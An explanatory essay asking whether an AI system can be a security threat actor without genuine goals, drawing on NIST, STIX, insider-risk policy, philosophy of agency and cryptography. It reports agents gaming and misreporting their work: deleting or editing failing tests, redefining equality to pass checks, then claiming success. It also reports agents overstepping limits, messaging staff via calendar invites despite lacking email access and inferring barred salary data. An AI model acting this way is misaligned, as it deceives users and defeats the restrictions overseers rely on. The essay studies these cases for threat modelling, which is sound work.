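# Does a threat actor need genuine goals, or only goal-directed behavior?

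## What does it mean to call an AI system a threat actor?

In computer security, a threat actor is the party or thing identified in a threat model as the source of harmful action. A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause harm, what they could harm, by what route, and with what capability. A bank's threat model might include a criminal gang that sends staff fake login pages and an employee who already has the password to the customer database. Official definitions differ on what can count as an actor, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives three definitions of *threat actor*.

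Threat actors have usually been people or groups of people, but some recent threat models also include AI systems. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers attacks that plant hidden behavior in AI models, lists "misaligned AI agents" as possible attackers alongside nation-states, insiders and terrorist organizations. Critics regard such entries as a category mistake because, they argue, these programs have no intentions. Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "threat actor", which can mean several different things when applied to an AI system.

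### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce more text. Developers train it on billions or trillions of examples rather than writing rules for its behavior, and a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce errors in its output. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalize unwanted ones. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviors. A trained model can therefore behave in ways that nobody programmed or requested.

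By itself, a language model only produces text. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that acts on that text. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Simon Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The loop repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

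In that definition, Willison uses "goal" mainly to mean that the loop has a stopping point, and the goal may come from a user or another model. Willison also denies in the same post that AI agents can form their own goals and intentions as people do. So one can call a system an agent in the engineers' sense and still think it has no goals in any deeper sense.

### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. For example, any coding agent with write access to a project can delete files from it, and its propensity to do so is how often it deletes a file that is in its way.

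The two behave differently under measurement. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard model of test scores, in which the probability of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)).$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the transition, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves:

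$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

where $\theta$ is now the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, and $A$ is a scaling factor. Their illustration is a system with a taste for red that must pick the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds \$200, a much stronger preference does no damage. Persistence in a coding agent plausibly has this shape too: with too little, the agent gives up at the first failed test, and with too much, it gets rid of the test.

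Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behavior on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensities and capabilities together predicted behavior better than either alone. The measurement requires no assumption about what inside the system produces the tendency. Bengio and colleagues likewise define the capabilities that could let an AI system escape human control, such as deception and evading oversight, purely by outputs and effects. Their definition doesn't assume that the system is conscious. They add that, to escape, the system must also have a propensity to use these capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

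### Harm that someone ordered and harm that nobody did

In one familiar kind of threat model, a person misuses an AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. The hacker is the threat actor. The analyst asks who such people are and what the system adds to their abilities, and the defender tries to keep them from using its dangerous capabilities.

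The same Google DeepMind authors also describe misalignment, in which there is no malicious user and the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They sum up the driver of this risk as "The AI is an adversary". This is a much weaker claim about the system's mind than it sounds, because a footnote defines "knowingly" broadly. The term covers a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and also a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. Under a narrower definition, some of these cases would count as what the authors call mistakes, such as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it lacked the information that the line needed repair.

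Other threat models reach the same conclusion without using the word "know". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is mainly about AI agents that someone directs to attack the computers hosting them, but it notes that most of the same defensive work would help if a model began to act as an attacker without anyone directing it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) coins the term "agentic insider threat" for harm that arises from training and involves no outside adversary, and argues that the usual classifications by type of attack put this harm in the wrong category.

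Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, give the simplest argument that an AI model can be an insider risk without genuine goals. US government definitions of insider risk already cover people who do damage unwittingly, so authorized access and damaging action are enough. On that basis, they call the risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. The argument works for insider risk, but it doesn't show that a model resembles a spy, since a careless clerk is an insider risk too.

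### Four claims

Someone who calls an AI system a threat actor may be making any of these claims:

1. The harmful action starts with the system. The system is the source of causal initiative, meaning the point at which a harmful course of action is selected, as opposed to merely carried out.
2. The system's behavior is goal-directed: an observer predicts it well by supposing that it aims at some outcome.
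3. The system has a genuine goal, a real internal state that helps cause the behavior and is more than a useful description of it.
4. The system means harm, or deserves blame for it.

Each is a bigger claim about the system than the one before, but a later claim can be true when an earlier one is false. For example, an agent directed by a hacker may steer very skillfully toward the hacker's target. Its behavior is then goal-directed even though the attack did not start with it.

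Writers easily slip between claims about a system's behavior and claims about what causes it. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, which is a claim about behavior. Their chapter on loss of control describes misaligned systems as ones that "have goals" in conflict with those intentions, which on its face is a claim about what causes the behavior. Pistillo and colleagues include the cause in their definition, in which the model's goals deviate from what people intended and its actions deviate as a result. The difference is harmless for most purposes, but it matters when somebody objects that the system has no goals.

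### A deleted test

A small case shows how much the claims differ. Programmers check their code with tests, short programs that run the code on a known input and compare the result with the right answer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) reports a real session in which an agent was supposed to update a project's tests. When it failed to convert one, it deleted that test, noted in its written reasoning that it had removed a failing test, and then told the user, with a green check mark, that the tests were converted.

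*Did the deletion start with the agent?* The agent's job was to update the tests, and nothing in Zhang's account suggests that anyone wanted one deleted. To confirm this, an investigator would trace the record back from the deletion, looking for an order from the user or an instruction that a third party had planted in a file the agent opened. If there is neither, the deletion originated in the model's own output. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how developers build training tasks from old bug fixes and reward the agent when hidden tests pass at the end. Such training reinforces whatever earns the reward, and tampering with tests is a known way to earn it without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. The developers who set up that reward are therefore among the causes of the deletion, though they did not choose it.

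*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a clearer case. The researchers altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for instance by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. They told agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by disobeying. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, passed 76% of one set of these tasks and 54% of another, both drawn from real software projects. Those passes therefore can't be attributed to a user's order.

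A single deleted test can't show whether an agent's behavior was organized toward an outcome, because the agent may be steering toward passing the tests or may have a fixed habit of removing whatever fails. It would help to block the deletion and see whether the agent reaches the same result another way. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true, counted how often the test had called the code and changed the answer accordingly, or wrote a special response for the exact input under test. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used each method in more than 14% of the classified cheating runs, while Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests. Making the test files read-only worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1 but did not eliminate the other methods. On this evidence, the case for goal-directed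 behavior is stronger for OpenAI's 2025 models than for the Claude models, although using many methods is not quite the same as switching to a new one when the old one fails.

A genuine goal would require some state inside the model that represents "the tests pass" or "the job looks finished" and drives the steps toward it. Without one, the same behavior could come from separate habits, each triggered by some cue in the text, that together look like pursuit. The model's written reasoning doesn't show which is true, since it is more output from the same process, and neither does the model's sensitivity to wording. On a set of short programming problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report any flawed test, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the same strict prompt. GPT-5 may never have had a settled goal of passing, or it may have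 had a goal of satisfying the user, and the new prompt made clear how to do that.

Even if the agent had a genuine goal of finishing the job, it may not have meant harm. The damage, a project with one check fewer and a user who believes the check is still there, could have been a by-product. Intent in the wider sense includes knowingly bringing something about, so whether the agent intended the damage in that sense would depend on whether the model knew that its report was misleading, and on what counts as knowing here. Blame also requires a party that can answer for what it did. Willison thinks only people can, and quotes the claim, from a 1979 IBM training slide, that a computer can never be held accountable.

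### What hangs on the answer

An assessor whose threat model contains only human actors will test an AI system by playing the attacker. Shah and colleagues describe this method for misuse, in which the developer's own staff see how much harmful help they can get from the system. A system that refused every harmful request would do very well on this test. But the test would never reveal behavior like the deletion of the test file, because no one made a harmful request in that case. To find such behavior, assessors have to give the system ordinary work with an obstacle in it, as ImpossibleBench does, or search records of real use.

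Zhang did the latter with 8,600 coding sessions. In a public dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained severe cases of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained severe cases of an agent overstating its success. In sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The gap suggests that the rates depend heavily on who uses the agents and for what, so neither pair of figures applies to coding agents in general.

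Regulators have begun to call for this kind of testing. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for AI requires providers always to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and to consider the model's propensities as well as its capabilities. *A Systematic Survey* claims that no check before release can detect an agentic insider threat, but it defines such a threat as one that behaves correctly whenever someone is checking, so the conclusion is true by definition. The conclusion doesn't show how many real failures fit that definition, and at least one kind of failure, test tampering, shows up readily in tests.

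The answer also affects how assessors write up what they find. "The agent removed a failing test without permission" records an event and its source. "The agent works toward a pass" is a prediction, and it implies that locking the test files may not be enough. Saying that the agent *wants* to look successful leads readers to expect the same conduct in work that has no tests. Saying that it set out to deceive encourages them to blame the agent, possibly drawing attention away from the company that trained it. A label can also suggest more than was measured. Zhang counts a session as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, if the record shows malicious intent, or if the consequences were serious, so the 1.9% does not measure how often agents acted with malice. The choice of words matters far more when the damage is larger, as in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating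 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Skeptics about language models hold that these systems have no understanding or intentions, so calling one an actor misdescribes a tool. In their view, the actors are the people who build, deploy and use the system, and harm that nobody ordered is a malfunction those people are responsible for.

Their opponents hold that a threat model exists to anticipate harm, so a system can be a threat actor if harmful action starts with it or if its behavior is reliably directed at a harmful outcome. In their view, a security analyst can leave open whether the system also has genuine goals or deserves blame.

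## Do security standards require a threat actor to have intent?

Most security standards do not require a threat actor to have intent. Among the main definitions, only the one in STIX, a format for sharing information about attacks, requires malicious intent, and even STIX has a category for people who do harm by accident. Far more of the definitions require the actor to be a person or a group of people. That requirement is separate from intent, since a careless employee is a person with no harmful intent. Anyone who thinks an AI agent can have intentions still has to explain how it fits a definition written for people.

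### Who or what the definitions cover

None of the three definitions of a threat actor in NIST's glossary mentions intent, but they cover different ranges of actors. One, "an individual or a group posing a threat," limits the term to people and would include a clerk who keeps losing laptops. Another is "the source of risk that can result in harmful impact." Read literally, that includes a leaking pipe above a server room. The third, "the instigators of risks with the capability to do harm," doesn't mention people. To instigate something is to set it going, so this is the official wording closest to a source of causal initiative, although in ordinary English instigators are usually people.

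STIX, a format organizations use to exchange machine-readable records about attacks, is stricter. *STIX v2.1* (2025), maintained by the standards body OASIS, defines threat actors as "actual individuals, groups, or organizations believed to be operating with malicious intent." An AI agent does not meet this definition, both because it is not an individual in the intended sense and because nobody has shown that it means harm.

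But STIX contradicts its own definition. Its list of actor types includes "insider-accidental," a non-hostile insider who unintentionally exposes the organization to harm. Its list of motivations includes "accidental," with the example of a dedicated employee who does damage through distraction or poor training. These entries probably come from the chipmaker Intel, whose catalog of attackers includes non-hostile types and matches STIX's descriptions of attackers' resources almost word for word.

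The word "believed" in the STIX definition also matters because analysts rarely get to question a criminal gang, so they infer what it wants from what it attacks and how. An earlier version, OASIS's *STIX v1.2.1 Part 7 Threat Actor*, describes malicious actors by their "presumed intent and historically observed behavior." So even where a standard requires intent, the evidence for it is mostly behavior. A skeptic can answer that the inference is safe for gangs because we already know that people have intentions, but we don't know that about language models.

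An analyst could record an AI agent in STIX as a threat actor or as a "tool," but both options are imperfect. The format would accept a threat-actor record, because the record can point to an "identity" and an identity can be a computer system, but the definition of a threat actor rules out such an entry. STIX defines a tool as legitimate software that threat actors can use in attacks. That definition works well for an agent that a hacker directs, but an agent that nobody directed would be recorded as a tool that no one was using.

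### Threat agents and the reckless employee

Some standards use the term "threat agent," which tends to be broader. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, define a threat agent as an entity that can act adversely on assets. Their examples include hackers, computer processes, and accidents. In a July 2016 message on an OASIS mailing list, a participant in the work on STIX described "threat agent" as more general than "threat actor" and broad enough to include acts of God.

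Intel's version covers only humans, but it handles intent more carefully than the other standards do. *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) describes 22 types of people who could harm the company's information, from government spies to untrained employees. Eight attributes define each type, including intent, access, skill and willingness to break the law. Intent is either hostile, for agents who start out intending to harm or misuse Intel's assets, or non-hostile, for agents who mean to protect those assets but do harm "accidentally or mistakenly."

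One of the non-hostile types is the reckless employee, who "knowingly and deliberately circumvents safeguards for expediency" but intends no serious harm. An AI agent that breaks a rule to finish its task is very similar. The reckless employee fits awkwardly under Casey's definition of non-hostile, because the employee bypasses the safeguard on purpose and only the harm is accidental. "Did it act intentionally?" is therefore too vague a question for a threat model, since an employee can prop open a fire door on purpose without intending the burglary that follows.

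Casey included people who mean no harm because attackers who get a lot of publicity also get too much of the security budget, which Casey calls the "TV news effect," while well-meaning staff cause damage that nobody planned for. Casey also recommends that risk managers choose threat agents by their attributes rather than their names, because people have preconceptions about names. The same advice would help with the phrase "threat actor," which makes many readers think of a criminal before they read a definition. When Intel (2015) later added motives to the library, it said the overall purpose was to predict what a class of attackers might do.

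### Insider risk covers harm that nobody meant

US policy on insider threats explicitly doesn't require intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, published by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, refers to "unintentional or malicious threat actors," so in its usage a threat actor needn't mean any harm. Pistillo and colleagues rely on a 2012 definition from the National Insider Threat Task Force, which covers any insider whose use of "her/his authorized access" harms US security, "wittingly or unwittingly." The only conditions are authorized access and damaging action.

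Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models meet both conditions, access and damaging actions. They report that the US military runs AI models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached over 1.3 million users. They also match behavior seen in tests to existing categories of insider harm. A model that secretly reports information to outsiders could commit a "leak" under the rules, and one that discloses classified material by mistake could cause a "spill." They acknowledge that misbehavior in a controlled, adversarial test does not necessarily carry over to deployment. But mistakes are enough to meet the definition, and it is undisputed that models make them.

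The word "her/his" is the weak point. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most existing policies refer to "a person" or "personnel," so AI models fit the reasoning behind the policies better than the wording. They call this a coverage gap and suggest that it could make a model riskier than a human insider, because agencies already run programs to detect and stop human insiders. An agency could close the gap with a fairly small change, replacing "a person" with "a person or an AI system," without adding anything about the system's state of mind.

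Adapting the programs themselves would be harder. Agencies vet staff against common guidelines, keep checking them afterward, monitor what they do on classified networks, and approach people who seem to be heading toward a hostile or negligent act. It's unclear what approaching a model in this way would mean. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing models adversarially in the conditions where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the tests and monitoring fail. An agency can do all of this without knowing what the model intends.

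Standards that don't require intent can still distinguish between kinds of unintended harm. *Our Approach*, from MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government, divides non-malicious insiders into negligent, mistaken and outsmarted ones. It does this because "negligent" implies intent and blame, and organizations can increase their risk by treating all non-malicious insiders as negligent. The distinction carries over quite well to AI agents. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page resembles an employee outsmarted by a con artist, and better training on the agent's own task would do little to help.

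### NIST's four kinds of threat source

Whether something counts as an adversary has practical consequences in NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. The guide defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system, so there need not be anyone behind it. It calls the cause of the event the threat source. In the guide's example, the same event, a server going offline, can result from an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure.

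The guide sorts threat sources into four categories:

- **Adversarial:** individuals, groups, organizations or states that seek to exploit the organization's dependence on its computers and information.
- **Accidental:** erroneous actions by individuals in the course of their everyday work.
- **Structural:** failures of equipment, environmental controls or software, caused by aging, exhausted resources or other conditions beyond the expected operating limits.
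- **Environmental:** natural and man-made disasters, and failures of outside infrastructure that the organization depends on but doesn't control.

Analysts first categorize a threat source, and the category determines which ratings apply. They rate an adversary on its capability, its intent and how narrowly it targets the organization. They rate other sources only on the range of effects, which runs from minimal damage to damage that involves almost all of the organization's systems. Analysts therefore don't rate the intent of a source they have categorized as structural.

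Human intent is not enough to make a source adversarial. The guide lists bombing under environmental sources, next to floods and hurricanes, although bombers act intentionally. The categories seem to depend more on what a defender of computer systems can usefully analyze than on what anyone intended.

The guide is also inconsistent about whether an adversary needs intent. Its description of adversarial sources and every level of its intent scale use the word "seek." The scale runs from an adversary that seeks to disrupt or deface the organization's systems and doesn't care who notices to one that seeks to destroy a core part of the organization's mission. An agent that is trying to complete the job it was given has no obvious place on this scale. But the glossary defines an adversary as a party that "conducts *or* has the intent to conduct detrimental activities" (emphasis added), and under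 that wording the conduct is enough. The description and the glossary both restrict adversaries to individuals, groups, organizations and governments or states.

### The 2026 request for information

In January 2026, CAISI, a center within NIST, asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes three kinds of risk that come from building a machine-learning model into a larger system. Attackers may manipulate the model, for example by hiding instructions in material it reads. Someone may have planted a backdoor in it. Even an uncompromised model may behave in ways that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. The notice gives the example of models that engage in specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating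 its purpose, or that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives."

A US government body now recognizes a security risk that involves no attacker. Its notice defines the risk by the model's behavior and does not call the model a threat actor. Words like "pursue" and "objectives" appear only in the examples and are not defined. The notice is a request for comments, not a standard, so it doesn't require anyone to include such a model in their threat modeling.

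Anthropic (2026) replied that NIST's existing guidance on securing AI systems has no category for this risk. According to the company, that guidance covers outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse one, but not a working, uncompromised agent that stays within its permissions and still does harm. It gives three examples:

- An agent misreads a request to delete certain emails and deletes far more than the user wanted.
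- An agent with no access to email gets a message to someone by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent that is barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, public information and offer letters.

Anthropic argues that NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't fit these cases. An incident has to occur "without lawful authority," but the user gave the agent access to the calendar. The salary example also involves no breach of confidentiality in the technical sense, because the agent was allowed to read every document it used. Anthropic adds that NIST nearly filled this gap in 2024, when its draft guidance on generative AI named misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version left this out.

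Anthropic's criticism is fair for the documents it discusses, but it goes too far in saying that NIST's publications consistently assume a human attacker or misuser. The 2012 guide has always covered errors and software failures. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in describing these cases as failures "where nothing malfunctioned." A customer whose agent sends messages after losing access to email might reasonably call the product defective.

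Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among respondents that AI agents pose new security threats and that security worries are holding back their adoption. Respondents also largely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to provide guidance on implementation, help organizations share information and promote standards. These findings are good evidence that practitioners see a problem, but they don't settle how an analyst should classify an agent, since someone could accept all of them and still regard agents as unusually complicated software that fails in unusual ways.

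### Sorting an agent that breaks a rule

Anthropic's calendar example is a good test of NIST's four categories. Suppose the company had also told the agent not to message staff. The agent needs a colleague's answer to finish its task but has no email access, so it breaks that rule by putting the question in a calendar invitation.

*Environmental* is easy to exclude, because the company installed the agent and can switch it off.

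The agent doesn't fit the guide's wording for an *adversarial* source, because it is not a person, organization or state and was not seeking to exploit the company. However, the guide describes only adversaries as reacting to defenses. It calls this "threat shifting," which includes waiting, choosing an easier target, adding resources and changing the method of attack. The agent met a barrier and used a different method, so in this respect it behaved like an adversary.

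The agent was doing its everyday work, which fits the *accidental* category, but that category covers erroneous actions, and the invitation did what it was supposed to do. Intel's reckless employee is also hard to classify, because someone who knowingly bypasses a safeguard to save time is neither trying to exploit the company nor making a slip. NIST's categories therefore had this gap before AI agents existed, and analysts could tolerate it because they already knew how to deal with employees.

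*Structural* is the only category that explicitly includes software, so an analyst who follows the text would have to put the agent there and treat the forbidden message as a failure under conditions "which exceed expected operating parameters." The category fits poorly because no component broke down, but it fits the agent better than "individual" or "state" does.

The other two examples in Anthropic's letter would be classified differently from the calendar one. The agent that deleted too many emails seems to have made an ordinary mistake, so "accidental" would suit it well if that category included software. The salary example is harder to classify than the calendar one because it's not clear that the agent broke any rule. "AI agent" is therefore unlikely to work as a single entry in any of the four categories.

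### What the analyst would assess differently

The choice between adversarial and structural changes most of the assessment:

| | Agent filed as adversarial | Agent filed as structural |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings** | Capability, intent and targeting | Range of effects |
| **Basis for estimating likelihood** | The three ratings above | Past failures and other data |
| **Meaning of a clean record** | Weak reassurance, since a capable adversary may be waiting | Evidence that the failure is rare |
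| **Expected result of blocking a route** | The agent may try another route | Failures by that route stop |

The categories also affect which events the analyst considers. Under NIST's guide, an organization can drop certain threat events from its assessment if it has found no adversary capable of causing them. The guide's list of adversarial events includes installing software that secretly collects network traffic. A company that trusts its staff and has cut a system off from the internet might reasonably drop that event. If an AI agent on the system is capable of installing such software, the company should keep the event in its assessment, but an analyst who has classified the agent as a structural threat source has no reason to do so.

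The difference matters most after the company adds a safeguard. Suppose agents do $n$ jobs a month and take a particular forbidden route in a fraction $p$ of them. The company then blocks that route completely. If $r$ is the fraction of blocked attempts in which the agent finds another forbidden route, the expected number of violations falls from $np$ to

$$npr.$$

If the company classifies the agent as structural, it is assuming that $r = 0$. With 10,000 jobs a month and a violation in 0.3% of them, it starts with 30 violations a month and expects the block to eliminate them. If $r$ is actually 0.6, 18 a month will still occur, through routes the company may not be watching.

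An analyst can estimate $r$ without deciding whether the agent has intentions, by closing the usual route and recording what the agent does next. ImpossibleBench did something similar by making test files read-only. A low value of $r$ would support the structural reading, as would Princeton researchers' evidence that agents are often unreliable. A high value would show adaptivity, the trait that makes adversaries hardest to defend against.

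Labeling an agent adversarial can also mislead an analyst. Someone who expects an enemy will look for motives and hidden plans and may never try asking the agent to stop, since no one would expect a clearer instruction to stop a ransomware gang. In ImpossibleBench, a stricter instruction stopped nearly all of GPT-5's cheating on one set of problems, but not o3's. Although the two models came from the same company in the same year, a single label would have been wrong about at least one of them.

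NIST presents its categories as a starting point that organizations should tailor to their own conditions, so an analyst doesn't have to choose between them. A threat model could have a separate entry for AI agents and rate each one on its capability, its range of effects and how often it finds a way around a block. Range of effects is especially important because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same tendencies. The intent rating could stay blank until someone finds a way to measure intent.

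## What separates a source of causal initiative from an agent in the philosophical sense?

Causal initiative is a fact about a particular event, while agency is a capacity. An investigator looking for the source of initiative behind a break-in asks where the plan came from. Most philosophers decide whether something is an agent by asking whether it can act for reasons, which usually means having beliefs, desires or intentions that cause its behavior. A clerk who unknowingly carries out a fraudster's instructions is an agent but not the source of the fraud, and a machine might start something harmful without having any reasons.

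### Acting for a reason

The standard philosophical account of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, they held that an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you come home, turn on the light and unintentionally alert a burglar. Alerting the burglar is something you did, because it was the same event as turning on the light, which you meant to do.

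Davidson added that an action is intentional only if the agent's own mental states cause it in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought of letting go unnerves the climber so much that the rope slips. The desire caused the slip, but the climber didn't let go on purpose. The most persistent problem for this theory has been saying exactly what "the right way" means.

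Even this demanding account doesn't require malice. For the deletion of the test in Zhang's coding session to count as an action, the AI agent must have intended something, such as getting the tests to pass, and that intention must have caused the deletion. Whether an AI system can have intentions depends on one's view of the mind. Daniel Dennett argues that it is enough if describing a system as having beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well, and on that view there is no obvious reason an AI system couldn't have intentions. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states with the right content, and the encyclopedia calls it "far from obvious" that artificial systems have them.

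Philosophers widely agree that an agent initiates its actions, but they disagree about what initiating an action involves. Davidson's followers hold that an agent initiates an action when its desires or intentions cause the action, so on their view initiative requires something like intent. A minority hold that an agent can start an action spontaneously, without a reason or prior intention. This would separate initiative from intent, but it helps little with machines because it relies on uncaused acts of will or a special causal power that agents have.

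### Agency without beliefs or desires

Some accounts of agency do not require mental states. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be an active source of its interactions with them, and regulate this activity by some goal or norm. A bacterium can meet all three, since it maintains its own boundary and adjusts its behavior in ways that keep it alive.

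A gliding bird helps explain what an "active source" is. The wind supplies nearly all the energy and the bird moves its wings only slightly, but it seems wrong to say that the wind is taking the bird somewhere. So the source of an activity can't simply be whatever powers it. The same is true of an AI agent. A data center supplies the electricity and a user supplies the first prompt, but neither fact shows what determined the agent's course of action.

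AI agents do badly on the other conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues observe that people usually call a robot an individual because its parts are bolted together or because it is useful to treat them as one thing. An AI agent's parts aren't even physically joined. They are a model, some software and a growing record of text, and engineers decide which of these belong to it. Unlike a bacterium, an AI agent doesn't keep itself in existence through its ordinary activity. Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things, but they concluded that artificial systems had a long way to go. Their definition may be a good one for biology, but it is the wrong test for a threat model, because a program can do a great deal of damage without maintaining itself.

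A more permissive account comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J.W. Sanders. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they give these criteria:

- **Interactivity:** the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. The strengths of a language model's internal connections normally stay the same while people use it, so an observer who looks only at the model sees a fixed rule for turning input into output, and no adaptability. An observer who looks at a whole session may see an agent try one method, fail, add the error message to its record and switch to another. Both descriptions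 are accurate, but a network's defender has to deal with the second.

Floridi and Sanders hold that a system can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility, an approach they call "mind-less morality". *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) takes up the question of responsibility, which they set aside, and examines whether a program that rewrites itself could ever become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

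However, these criteria don't identify who started a particular attack. An AI agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page may be interactive, autonomous and adaptable the whole time, even though the person who hid them planned the attack.

### The adversary in cryptography

Cryptographers have for decades defined adversaries without reference to minds. Goldreich (2019) explains in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that it makes little sense to assume anything about an attacker's strategy, because the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try methods the designer never imagined. Goldreich thinks a designer can justify assumptions only about the attacker's computing abilities. Designers usually assume that the attacker can run any algorithm, including one that makes random choices, as long as its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter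 such as the length of the key.

UNCG's *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a university handout, shows how this works in a simple game. The adversary may encrypt any messages it likes. It then submits two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, chosen at random, and guesses which one it was. Pure guessing wins half the time, so the adversary's advantage is

$$\left|\,P(\text{win}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|.$$

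An encryption scheme is secure in this sense if every adversary within the limit on running time has a negligible advantage. Suppose a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, and the secret message is either "Yes" or "No". The adversary encrypts "Yes" and compares the result with the encrypted secret, so it wins every time. This adversary is an algorithm a few lines long, and nobody would say it wants to know the secret.

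The handout raises the question of whether an algorithm can really stand in for a person with judgment and intuition. It sets the question aside as philosophical, because modern ciphers are so complex that attackers have to automate their attacks anyway. Cryptographers can set it aside partly because the rules of the game already specify the adversary's objective. Someone writing a threat model for an AI agent has no such rules, and has to work out which harmful outcomes the agent's behavior might lead to.

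### Broken parts as traitors

Engineers go further and treat broken equipment as if it were treacherous. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies computers that must agree when some of them are faulty. A faulty computer may send different information to different parts of the system, which is worse than stopping. The paper presents the problem as a story about generals surrounding a city, some of whom may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

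With three generals and one traitor, no method works if the generals can only send ordinary messages. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. So Lieutenant 1 must attack whenever the commander tells it to. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells it to. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

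A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order it received, and each then follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, a loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants are all loyal and end up comparing the same three reports, so they still agree. In general, to tolerate $m$ traitors there must be at least

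$$n = 3m + 1$$

generals. The proof that fewer won't do is short. If $3m$ generals could cope with $m$ traitors, then three generals could each play the parts of $m$ of them. One traitor among the three would control only $m$ parts, so the three would have a method that works, which is impossible.

In the engineering version, "loyal" means not faulty. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty unit that sends a weak electrical signal, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1, though nothing in the unit chose to deceive them. Designers who need very high reliability still treat the unit as a traitor because they can't rule out any pattern of faults, including the one a traitor would choose.

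A security team can plan for the worst an AI agent could do without believing that the agent has intentions, and skeptics have no reason to object. But modeling the agent as an adversary is not evidence that it is one.

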